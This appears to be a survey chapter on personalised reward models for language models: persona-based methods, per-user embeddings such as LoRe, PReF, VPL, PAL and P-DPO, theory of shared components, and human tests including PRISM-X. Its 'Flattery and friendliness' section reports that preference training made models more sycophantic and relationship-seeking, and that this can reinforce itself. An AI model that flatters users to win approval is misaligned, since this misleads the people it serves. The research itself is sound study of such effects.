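Most public preference datasets don't identify users, so there is no history to summarise. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model to imagine a persona for each answer, chosen and rejected, that explains why someone might prefer it. In their example, someone asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. The chosen answer is simple and direct, so someone who values simplicity would prefer it. The rejected answer adds advice on packaging, which a more practical person might prefer.

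To check the personas, the researchers had GPT-4o read each one and predict which answer the person would like. For personas written by Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time. Its predictions were slightly less accurate for personas based on rejected answers. Three PhD students rated 80 personas and found both kinds plausible, but thought those for rejected answers would apply to fewer people.

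A plausible persona for the rejected answer is useful because it allows the same two answers to appear with opposite labels. If every persona in a dataset agrees with the majority, a reward model can ignore the persona and learn which answer is better in general. But if the brownie pair appears twice, once for each persona, a model that ignores the persona must give the same answer both times, so it is right half the time. A model has to read the persona to get its average loss below 0.693, the loss from scoring both answers equally. PersonaFeedback's training pairs don't appear with opposite labels, since the persona-based answer always wins.

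Balepur and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to write answers that suit a persona, without training a separate reward model. They used only the chosen answers' personas. Training on rejected answers and their personas helped little, probably because those answers were worse on average. That might be less of a problem for a reward model, which only has to compare answers, not imitate them.

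The rejected answers' personas were a more useful test. The researchers compared the persona-trained model with one trained by DPO without personas but given the persona as an instruction when answering. Another language model judged which answer was better and which was more personalised. The score is the average lead on these two counts, ignoring ties, so winning 60% of comparisons on one and 50% on the other gives a lead of 10%. The persona-trained model led by an average of 13% for chosen answers' personas and about 23% for rejected answers' personas. Ordinary preference training already serves common tastes fairly well but is weaker on less common ones.

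However, an annotator may have rejected an answer simply because it was worse, and a language model can invent a reason to like almost any answer. GPT-4o's 91% shows that the explanations make sense, but doesn't measure how many users hold those preferences. The judge of personalisation agreed with two of the researchers only 62% of the time. In a study, eight students wrote their own personas and generally found the persona-trained model's answers more personalised, though the difference was clear on only one of two sets of questions.

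### Readable text and lost detail

A user can read a description such as "likes short, direct answers" and add "but show me the figures when money is involved". A user's own words can also be as useful as a persona that a model infers. In a preliminary test on a sample of the PRISM dataset, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave o3 different kinds of information about each participant.

| What o3 reads about the participant | Accuracy |
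|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| Participant's own instructions for an AI | 64.2% |
| Persona, instructions and ratings of what matters | 66.2% |

Combining the persona with the participant's own words worked best, though the differences are modest, so the two probably contain some different information. An assistant could show users an inferred persona and ask them to correct it. Nam and colleagues also see an advantage in short summaries being easy to review and edit.

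Shortening a history to a few lines can leave out preferences that matter only occasionally. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this in a related system trained to write summaries that help predict users' actions. When the reward was the log-probability of the correct prediction, the summaries focused on past activities, the most decisive evidence, and left out subtler information from other sources. PLUS uses a similar reward. If Ruth asks about money once a month, mentioning it in her summary adds little to the reward, and someone reading the summary couldn't tell that anything was missing.

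A readable persona can also give users a false impression of control. If a user deletes a line from her persona, the reward model may still infer the same preference from the accompanying examples. To give her that control, a developer using SynthesizeMe would also have to let her inspect and remove the examples, which are the part that helped the larger model most.

An edit may also make the reward model worse at predicting her choices if she is mistaken about her own habits. The developer then has to decide whether to follow her stated wishes or her past behaviour. Following the text without question is also risky. Balepur and colleagues found that their model treated every persona as harmless, and that a badly chosen one could lead it to give inaccurate or biased answers. They suggest screening personas before the model uses them and training the model to decline harmful ones.

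## Reward models that learn a vector for each user

A persona can only record preferences that someone has put into words. Researchers can instead represent each user by a vector called a user embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts so that the reward model predicts that user's choices. If a user keeps choosing short answers, training adjusts their vector so that the reward model scores short answers higher, even if nobody has described this preference.

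### Shared components and personal weights

Most of these methods assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few ingredients:

r(u, x, y) = w(u) · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of K component scores for answer y to prompt x, which are the same for every user, and w(u) is a list of K weights for user u. The dot product multiplies each component score by its weight and adds the results. PersonalLLM's simulated users follow the same formula, but their components are existing reward models. For real people, a researcher has to learn both the components and the weights from the choices people make.

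Suppose there are two components, brevity and warmth, and answer A scores 1 higher than answer B on brevity and 0.5 lower on warmth. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's lead is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7, which gives a 67% chance that she prefers A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the lead is −0.2 and the chance is 45%.

Sharing the components saves a lot of data. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes an existing reward model that turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and learns a table that converts these into component scores. With ten components, the shared table has 40,960 entries. Each user then adds only ten weights, whereas a separate reward model of the same simple kind would need 4,096 weights per user.

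### Learning the components and the weights together

LoRe (short for low-rank reward modelling) chooses the components and everyone's weights to minimise

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ −log σ(w(u) · [φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)]),

where the inner sum covers user u's n_u preference pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the factorised reward in it. Dividing by n_u stops people with many choices from dominating the components.

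LoRe also requires each user's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1. A component that rewards brevity therefore can't represent a preference for long answers, so the model needs another component for users who like them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) reuses LoRe but allows negative weights. Its annotators are simulated people from different centuries. The typical sixteenth-century traditionalist has a negative weight on equality, while the typical modern progressive has a positive one.

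Shenfeld and colleagues use the same factorised reward in their method, PReF, without LoRe's restriction on the weights. They found that training was unstable and runs on the same data could produce models of quite different quality. One cause is that only the product of weights and components affects the loss. Doubling every component and halving every weight leaves every prediction unchanged, so either set can grow very large.

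The method gets its starting values by arranging users' choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and applying singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main patterns in a table. It also adds a penalty for large weights. Removing either change made the results vary more between runs.

The table is useful only if different people have judged the same answers. Shenfeld and colleagues consider the learning problem ill-posed without this overlap, so they added simulated judgements to PRISM. Bose and colleagues nevertheless trained LoRe on PRISM as it stands, relying on similarities between the texts of different answers.

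### Fitting a new user

For a new user, both methods keep the components fixed and fit only that user's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is much easier than the original training because any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum.

Suppose a new user first chooses answer A from the example, which was briefer and less warm than B. Under LoRe's rules, the weights that best fit this choice are 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth. If she then prefers an answer that is 1 higher on warmth and 0.5 lower on brevity than the alternative, the best fit changes to 0.5 for each. PReF's penalty reduces such large changes from a single choice by pulling the weights towards zero until there is enough evidence.

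The questions also matter. PReF picks the pair of answers about which the user's current weights leave the most doubt. If Δ is the difference between two answers' component scores, it looks for the largest value of

Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ, where H = Σ σ′(gap) Δ Δᵀ + βI.

The matrix H adds up the information from earlier questions about each component. The term σ′(gap) is largest when the model gives both answers an equal chance of being preferred, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose the user has compared four pairs that differed by 1 in brevity and not at all in warmth, that the model gave even odds each time, and that β is 0.1. Another such pair would score 0.9, while a pair that differed by 1 in warmth alone would score 10. The method would therefore choose the warmth pair, and it can generate two answers that differ in this way.

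In simulations, 15 questions chosen like this worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that using more than about six components helped little when each user had answered 40 questions. Extra components can describe people more finely, but each one adds a weight to estimate.

In a test with 28 real volunteers, each person's first 15 choices set the weights and the next 15 tested the result. The personalised answers had a 67% win rate over GPT-4o's, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The weighted components came from 84 simulated users, each with two assigned traits, such as liking concise answers. Preferences learned from simulated users were therefore of some use with real people, although the volunteers did not compare the personalised answers with answers tuned to all users' preferences together.

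### Inferring a hidden variable

LoRe and PReF solve a small fitting problem for every new user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a second network, the encoder, to read a few of the user's choices and produce her vector directly. The method, VPL, treats the vector z as a hidden variable that explains her choices. The encoder gives a range of plausible values for z rather than a single one. Training maximises

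E[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the vectors help predict the user's choices, averaged over the encoder's range q. The second penalises moving q away from p, a standard starting range shared by all users. If a user's choices reveal little, q should therefore stay close to p. The reward model is a neural network that takes both z and the answer as input, so the score does not have to be a weighted sum.

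The width of the range shows how uncertain the model is about a user, and can also help choose which questions to ask. In a simulated robot task, choosing the most informative questions achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

Personal rewards can be difficult to use in reinforcement learning because choices show only the gaps between scores, and in practice the size of those gaps varied widely between users. In VPL, Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer the item to the alternatives in the data. This puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, which improved results in the robot tasks.

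The users in VPL's language experiments were all simulated. In a test with two users, one preferred whichever answer was rated more helpful and the other preferred whichever was rated more honest. VPL built on Llama 2 was 76.4% accurate, against 47.2% for a pooled model. With four such users and the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so a pooled model had almost nothing to learn. Their encoder also read choices from a small fixed set of questions, which is closer to a sign-up questionnaire than to a history of ordinary chats.

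### Ideal points and prototypes

With a weighted sum, more of a component is always better or always worse for a given user, but many people want an answer of medium length. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead borrows a model from psychology in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closest to it.

PAL computes each person's ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototypes shared by the whole population. Suppose the ideal answer length is 50 words for one prototype and 450 for another. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal of 150 words, so she prefers a 120-word answer to one of 20 or 400 words. In practice, the points lie in a space with many dimensions, which a small neural network learns. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, and the score measures how closely the answer's direction matches the ideal's.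 Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of the factorised reward.

Chen and colleagues first tested PAL on simulated users who each had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and agreed only with statements that reflected it. Accuracy approached 100% when PAL had as many prototypes as there were interests and enough choices from each user.

On TL;DR, a dataset in which paid workers chose between summaries of Reddit posts, extra prototypes made almost no difference. Accuracy for workers in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype (in effect, a pooled model), 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way such datasets are made, in which researchers give annotators strict criteria and monitor their work, so the choices mostly reflect the criteria. In a dataset of AI-generated images with similar instructions, people who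 judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time.

### Comparing the methods

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe, VPL and PAL on the same data. The table shows each method's accuracy on users who were not in the training data, given a few of each user's choices.

| Dataset | New users | Choices per new user | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
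| TL;DR | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 real | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The result on PersonalLLM is the least surprising, because its users have exactly the structure that LoRe assumes. Bose and colleagues also used only each user's favourite and least favourite answers.

On TL;DR, LoRe's lead over the pooled model was small, and it was smaller with more training data. When each worker in the training set supplied 100 choices, LoRe was 5.6 points more accurate across old and new workers combined. With 150 choices, the lead was 2.8 points. It may have shrunk simply because the pooled model had more examples of what makes a good summary.

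LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is remarkable because it comes from about four choices per person. For any one user, LoRe's score is no more flexible than the pooled model's, because both are weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers. The gain should therefore come from differences between users' weights. Those differences could reflect users' tastes or the topics they talked about, since PRISM's participants chose their own topics. Giving each new user someone else's weights would show how much the gain depends on using that person's own.

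VPL and PAL hardly improved when Bose and colleagues gave them more choices from new users. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested methods on their own simulated users, VPL scored 78% and PReF 77% after five answers. After 20, VPL scored 80%, PReF 85% and PAL only 61%. Each team's method comes first in its own comparison, at least once users have answered enough questions, so the rankings deserve some caution. Kang (2026) also notes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that other researchers have found pooled models doing as well as personalised ones or better.

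### Personal vectors inside the language model

A developer can also skip the separate reward model and give the user's vector directly to the language model that writes the answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do this with P-RLHF in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector. P-RLHF puts ten extra vectors in front of the prompt, and these work like invented words that describe the user. Training adjusts these vectors and the language model together.

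In one version, each user's vectors are a common set plus a personal adjustment. In another, they are a weighted mixture of K shared sets, and only the weights are personal. The second version resembles LoRe, but the mixed vectors are input to a language model, so the reward is not a weighted sum.

The training objective, P-DPO, extends direct preference optimisation:

loss = −α log σ(g_u) − (1 − α) log σ(g_0)

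Here g_u is the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' implicit rewards with user u's vectors as input, and g_0 is the gap with a generic set of vectors. The implicit reward is that of ordinary DPO with the user added: β log(π(y|x, u) / π_ref(y|x)). P-DPO has no separate reward model, but a developer could use the implicit reward to score an answer by computing the answer's probability under the trained model and the original one.

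Each preference pair therefore adds two terms to the loss, one personal and one generic. If g_u is 1 and g_0 is −0.4, the personal loss is 0.31 and the generic loss is 0.91, and with α at 0.5 the total is 0.61. The personal term trains the model to predict that this user prefers the chosen answer. The generic term uses the same vectors for everyone's pairs, so those vectors capture what people's preferences have in common, and the model uses them for new users. Unlike LoRe, P-DPO as Li and colleagues tested it does not fit personal vectors for users who arrive after training, although it can use a written description of them.

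Li and colleagues tested P-DPO on six simulated users, each with one preference, such as concise or unfriendly answers. GPT-4 supplied the training labels and judged the results. P-DPO's answers won 91% of comparisons with those of an ordinary DPO model, and 70% with those of the original language model when the user's preference was written into its prompt. The original model had no preference training, so the 70% result does not show that a learned vector works better than a written preference.

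Li and colleagues also trained on real choices from PRISM, but GPT-4o judged the new answers by role-playing the participants. The best version won 65.8% of 76 comparisons with a DPO model given the same user descriptions. This figure is inflated because a tie counted as a win for both sides. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each score 60%. Kirk and colleagues later trained a P-DPO model on PRISM and had the participants themselves judge it. The participants preferred it only marginally to a model trained on pooled choices.

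### Too few choices, and the wrong lesson from them

Four choices are very little evidence about a person. If users pick against their own taste one time in ten, about 34% of them will have at least one misleading choice among their four. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that VPL assumes the choices it is given represent the user without noise.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, PAL with several prototypes could be less accurate than a pooled model when each user had supplied few choices. PAL also needed more choices from a new user as the number of prototypes grew.

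A vector can also predict a user's choices well for a reason that is unhelpful when a model writes answers. Li and colleagues replaced the real choices of ten TL;DR workers with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. After P-DPO training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three.

Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success, because the rule rewards the shortest possible text and the training data contained no empty examples to copy. For a real person they would be a failure, since someone who chooses the shorter of two summaries usually wants the same content in fewer words. All the choices were between non-empty summaries, so a model could not learn from them how short is too short. PAL's ideal points are better suited to learning that limit, provided that some of the user's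 choices were between answers that were too short and answers that were about right.

A vector may also encode what a user talks about instead of what she likes, and then fail when she changes the subject. LoRe's components can depend on the prompt, but each user's weights are the same for every subject. To fit Ruth, who wanted short answers about carpets and figures about mortgages, LoRe would need a component that scores figures highly only when money is involved.

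### Components that people can read

The components in the example had names, but real training produces only columns of numbers, and many different sets of columns give identical predictions. For instance, brevity and warmth could be replaced by their sum and their difference. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would then have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and a user with 0.2 and 0.8 would have 0.5 and −0.3. Every predicted choice would stay the same, but neither component would have a simple meaning. LoRe rules out this particular mixture by banning negative weights, but this doesn't guarantee readable components, and Freedman describes such components as not inherently interpretable.

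After training, Shenfeld and colleagues interpreted each component by giving GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on it and asking for a label. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits they had given the simulated users. This match is encouraging, but researchers have no list of real people's true traits to check the labels against.

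Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, instead change the training to separate the components. Their model has several small reward models, called experts, and a router that weights each expert according to the prompt. They found that in conventional versions the router weighted all experts almost equally and the experts behaved much alike. They added three terms to the loss. One pushes the router towards using few experts for each prompt, another keeps all the experts in use across the dataset, and the last penalises experts whose score gaps are correlated.

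They trained this "sparse" version on a dataset with four broad subjects, such as cooking and fiction, without giving it subject labels. Among the 50 prompts that gave an expert the most weight, 84.8% on average belonged to that expert's main subject, compared with 60.8% for a conventional model. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. On a larger dataset, accuracy fell by about one point, and a language model could describe what each expert's prompts had in common.

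These descriptions mostly concern tasks. One expert covers competition mathematics, another covers summaries, and another covers requests for help with harmful or illegal activities. A user who sees that her model relies heavily on the summary expert learns little about her own taste. This division by subject is natural because the router receives only the prompt.

The separated experts were still easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues kept them fixed and adjusted only the router, using 50 choices that favoured one quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. Accuracy averaged over seven qualities rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the conventional model gained 9.6 points. With only five examples, the gain was about 14 points. The sparse model started below 50% because some of these qualities reverse the usual preference, so part of the gain comes from correcting systematic errors. On PersonalLLM's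 simulated users, whose tastes are mixtures, adaptation added only 2.5 points, though the conventional models became slightly less accurate.

### How varied the users have to be

The accuracy of the shared components depends on how varied the users in the training data are. Suppose every user in the training data has weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For the first pair of answers, with differences of 1 in brevity and −0.5 in warmth, the model can learn only the combined gap of 0.7 from their choices. Differences of 0.7 and 0.7 would produce the same gap, so these choices can't distinguish the two possibilities. For a new user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the correct components give a 45% chance of preferring A, while the wrong ones give 67%. Training data from a second group with the new user's weights would have made it possible to rule out the wrong components.

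Kang turns this intuition into a theorem about learning from choices. Kang measures success by regret, the total reward lost by recommending something other than each user's best answer. The diversity condition roughly requires users' weights to vary enough to reveal any error in the shared components that would change some user's best answer. It holds whenever the weights span all K dimensions, which for ten components takes at least ten users with suitably different weights.

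Kang analyses a simple learner that keeps refitting the model and favours the answers it currently rates highly. If the condition holds, Kang proves that this learner's total regret stays within a fixed limit however long it runs. If the condition fails, regret must eventually grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learner in a broad class. Kang also proves that when learning from a fixed set of stored choices, the number of choices needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, so halving the permitted error adds a constant number of choices instead of doubling the total.

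The theorem assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared components, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to several answers, and that the set of users is fixed and finite. The possible models must also be bounded and well behaved. The strongest assumption is that every user has a single best answer to practically every prompt, ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin. Two answers that differ by one comma would violate this, although Kang argues that it is reasonable to treat answers as identical when their differences are imperceptible.

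The fixed margin also seems to make the diversity condition largely redundant. An error in the components that no current user's weights expose does not change any of their scores, and if an error changes the scores only slightly, the margin stops it from changing anyone's best answer. It is therefore hard to see how the condition could fail for the users in the data while the other assumptions hold, and Kang's result for stored choices does not list diversity as a separate assumption. The error in the example harmed only the new user, and the theorem does not cover people outside the original set.

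Kang tested the theory only in simulation. With ten users and ten components, regret grew early and then almost stopped growing over 400,000 rounds. The simulated users met the diversity condition, so the experiment does not show what happens without it. The learner also had about 40,000 choices per user, roughly ten thousand times as many as Bose and colleagues had for each person in PRISM.

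## Human tests of personalised answers

A personalised reward model is only worth building if people prefer the answers it helps to produce, and accuracy in predicting past choices does not show whether they do. Researchers have to show new answers to the users themselves, which few do. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* counts 31 papers on personalisation at ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology, only two of which included studies with real end users.

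In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained personalised models on ratings that PRISM participants gave in late 2023, then brought back 530 of the original 1,500 participants in September 2025 to judge the models. The returning participants were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, and their mix of ages, genders and regions was similar to that of the original group.

### How PRISM-X worked

Each participant compared four versions of Llama 3.1:

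- The generic model was the 8-billion-parameter version as Meta released it, which had already had some preference training.
- The pooled model was the same one after ordinary DPO on all the PRISM ratings.
- The personal model learned from the same ratings with P-DPO, which gives each user a set of learned vectors.
- The prompted model had no PRISM training, but its instructions included a text about the participant.

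The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four variants of the prompted model. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its prompt contained either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary that GPT-4o wrote from the participant's earlier conversations, ratings and stated wishes.

Participants held four conversations with all the models at once. Three followed PRISM's original types (anything, values and controversy), and the fourth was a new type about their emotional wellbeing. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, saw four answers side by side and picked a favourite. After at least two more minutes of chatting, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers concealed the models' identities with labels such as "Model A", which they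 reassigned every time.

| Model | Favourite after one answer | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The order was the same on all three measures. The prices are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody could actually buy a subscription.

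### What knowing the individual added

The pooled model learned nothing about any particular person, yet it had about three quarters of the personal model's lead over the generic model. The personal vectors added a statistically significant 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. The difference in how often participants ranked each model first is not significant, and the difference in first choices falls just short of significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Across the full rankings, the personal model beat the pooled one 51% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%).

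Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how the researchers treated technical failures. Participants sometimes saw an error message instead of an answer, and a failure on the first turn cut a model's rating by about 56 points. The pooled model failed more often than the others, and the main analysis adjusts for this statistically. When the researchers instead left out every conversation with an error, the gap was about 0.9 points. It was 0.7 when they left out all four conversations if any one had failed, and 0.4 when they left out every participant who had seen an error.

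The gap also varied with the type of conversation. The table shows how far each model's ratings were above the generic model's, calculated from Kirk and colleagues' estimates for each type.

| Conversation | Pooled | Personal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | +4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 |
| Emotional wellbeing | +3.7 | +5.3 | +1.6 |
| Values | +4.9 | +6.7 | +1.8 |
| Controversy | +4.7 | +7.5 | +2.7 |

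The personal vectors gave no advantage when people could talk about anything, which is the setting closest to ordinary use. They seemed to help most with controversial subjects, where people presumably disagree most, but the differences between subjects could be due to chance and need to be tested again. Encouragingly, both trained models kept most or all of their lead in conversations about wellbeing, even though they were trained on ratings from other kinds of conversation.

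Kirk and colleagues expected that training a model on people with contradictory preferences would make it worse for each of them. They found no sign of this, and suggest that people share enough preferences for most users to benefit. The pooled model may also have learned some individual tastes from the prompts, particularly if participants returned with the same interests and writing style.

These results don't prove that individual tastes are unimportant. Participants had given only about 49 ratings each, and P-DPO had to represent each person as a mixture of ten shared sets of vectors. A method that learned more from each rating might produce a larger benefit. Some people may also gain much more than the average. If the vectors raised ratings by 15 points for one participant in ten and had no effect for the rest, the average gain would be 1.5 points. The study didn't test a model with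 another person's vectors, so it is unclear whether the small gain came from using the right person's.

### Why the prompted model came last

The prompted model had a written description of the participant, but people still liked it less than the generic model. Kirk and colleagues caution against concluding from this that prompting doesn't work. They used small open models with prompts they had not optimised, and think prompting probably works better with the strongest commercial models. Participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version about 6 points lower than the much smaller one, which suggests that something about the prompts or models was unhelpful. Including the GPT-4o summary in the prompt made little difference.

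The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of PRISM training and user information, because the personal model had both while the prompted model had only the information. Adding the same descriptions to the pooled model's prompt would separate them. The experiment does show that the personal model needs little compute to process user information, since its user vectors take up the space of ten tokens, compared with an average of 175 for the demographic prompt and 581 for the one with a summary.

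Participants were poor at identifying which model had information about them. When Kirk and colleagues asked which opening answer felt most personalised, participants named the one they liked best 79% of the time. They later rated how likely each model was to have information about their preferences. The pooled model, which had no information about them as individuals, scored 5.5 points higher than the generic model. The prompted model, which was given a description of them, scored 3.9 points lower than the generic model. A developer who asks users whether an assistant feels personalised may therefore mostly learn whether they like it.

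### Longer answers

PRISM's participants had tended to rate longer answers higher, and training on those ratings produced longer answers. The personal and pooled models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. When the researchers held other qualities constant, an extra 100 characters raised the odds that participants would choose an answer by 57%.

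Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated their main analyses, adjusting for length. In the table, the figures for favourites and top rankings are odds relative to the generic model, so 1 means no difference.

| Model | Favourite: before | Favourite: after | Ranked first: before | Ranked first: after | Rating: before | Rating: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 1.19 | +5.78 | +3.26 |
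| Pooled | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.19 | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −3.61 | −1.96 |

Much of the apparently better alignment was due to longer answers. Accounting for length removes the pooled model's advantage in first choices and most of the prompted model's disadvantage on the first two measures.

After adjusting for answer length, the personal model keeps some of its lead over the generic model, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that learning about the individual does more than lengthen answers. But the relevant comparison is with the pooled model. The personal model's lead over the pooled model in first choices stays at about 12%, because their first answers are equally long. In the rankings the two are now level, and in the ratings the gap halves to about 0.7 points.

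Adjusting for length probably removes some real preference from the rankings and ratings, because people may talk more to a model they like, which makes its side of the conversation longer. First choices don't have this problem, because participants made them before the conversations diverged. A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake either, since these answers were only about 60 words long and another sentence could easily have contained something useful.

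### Flattery and friendliness

Training also changed how the models answered. GPT-5.4 graded each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy (flattery, excessive agreement and reluctance to contradict the user), relationship-seeking (the AI presenting itself as a friend, for instance by claiming to share the user's experiences) and specificity (how concrete and tailored the answers were). The personal and pooled models scored higher than the other two on all three traits, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations that had more of each.

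Multiplying the increase in a trait by its association with ratings gives a rough idea of how much it contributed.

| Trait | Increase after training | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

On average, participants rated the two trained models 6.9 points higher than the other two. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking would account for about 1.8 of those points, or a quarter, if each trait caused the higher ratings. The experiment can't establish that because it didn't vary the traits separately. A grader might also label a warm reply to someone in distress as relationship-seeking when the warmth was appropriate. The personal model scored highest of the four on both traits, but its averages were still modest,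 at 3.1 for sycophancy and 3.6 for relationship-seeking.

The tendency towards flattery is still a concern because it can reinforce itself. If people choose the more flattering answer, training on those choices makes the next model more flattering, and people then choose among more flattering answers. Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect within conversations, where users' messages tended to be slightly more sycophantic after a more sycophantic message from the AI.

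Personalisation could make flattery a worse problem for some users and a smaller one for others. A pooled reward model scores flattery according to how much the average user likes it. A personalised model can learn to score it lower for users who dislike it, but it can also learn to score it higher for those who enjoy it most.

### What people say and what they do

Each participant's explicit judgements were fairly consistent. In 72% of cases, the model they rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by recording which model each participant wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each model. The top model on these behavioural measures matched the top model on an explicit measure only about 30% to 39% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

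A reward model trained on clicks and message counts would learn rather different preferences from one trained on ratings, and it's not obvious which is the better guide. The researchers had asked participants to talk to every model for long enough to form an opinion, so someone might send extra messages to a model because it had misunderstood them. In a commercial product, people stop when they have what they need, which also makes a long conversation hard to interpret.

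People's stated general preferences seem more stable. Participants reread the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. They had become much more experienced with language models in the meantime, with the share who used them every day rising from 5% to 32% and the share who had never used one falling from 19% to 2%. When given the chance to revise their statements, 47% did, changing about 121 characters on average. The wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

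This result is reassuring for a system that stores a user's instructions, but the test is lenient because people easily agree with their own words, especially broad ones such as "honest" or "unbiased". Participants did not rate their 2023 answers again, so the result does not show that their choices between particular answers were equally stable.

Kirk and colleagues also asked what information people would want an AI to learn from. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combined usefulness, comfort and control, written instructions averaged about 76 and ratings of answers 73. Chat history scored 64 and demographics 61. Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality, scored 50, and physical reactions recorded by a camera scored 36. Participants thus preferred telling the system what they like to having it work this out by watching them.

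### When the judges are not the users

The three annotators in the study by Zhang, Liu and August judged answers on behalf of real chatbot users, and rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. The average rating over all 1,101 judgements was 3.18 out of 5, where 3 meant no preference. The personalised answers were therefore not worse overall, but the facts about the user improved them very little, even though the annotators had picked out the relevant facts in advance.

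A deployed system has to find those facts itself, and the earlier stages of the study show how it can go wrong. The annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 of the facts that a language model had extracted from past conversations. In more than half of these, the model had inferred a lasting trait from a single event, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In others, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user, such as recording five years of marketing experience for someone who had asked for a fictional cover letter.

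Models also selected too many facts about the user. The annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given question, while the models selected 40% to 60%. One small model classed a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After training on the annotators' judgements, it classed creativity as irrelevant, on the grounds that a basic definition should stay the same for everyone. The share of its selections that the annotators agreed with rose from 27% to 61%.

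Judging the final answers was harder to automate. Zhang, Liu and August trained several small reward models on the annotators' ratings, but the models' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. The annotators' own ratings correlated with one another at 0.325 on average, which is too low a standard for the models if their target was the annotators' average rating, because averaging removes some of the noise. If all the annotators were equally noisy, a fourth person's ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three, and a perfect predictor of their shared opinion would reach about 0.77. The reward models therefore had room to improve, and more training data might have helped.

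Even a perfect score would not have shown what the users prefer, because the annotators were not the users and the questions came from another dataset, not from the users. Zhang, Liu and August suggest that future reward models may need to learn individual preferences instead of an average.

Other papers from 2026 are less clear about this distinction. *COPE* (2026) presents a method, developed with a simulated user, that updates a user's vector from occasional feedback. As a check, one annotator read a user's demographics and tastes and compared 204 pairs of answers, preferring the new method's answer in 120 cases and the alternative's in 36. The paper concludes that the method adapts to human preferences. A lead that large is unlikely to be chance, but it shows only that one reader found the new method's answers better suited to a description of a user.

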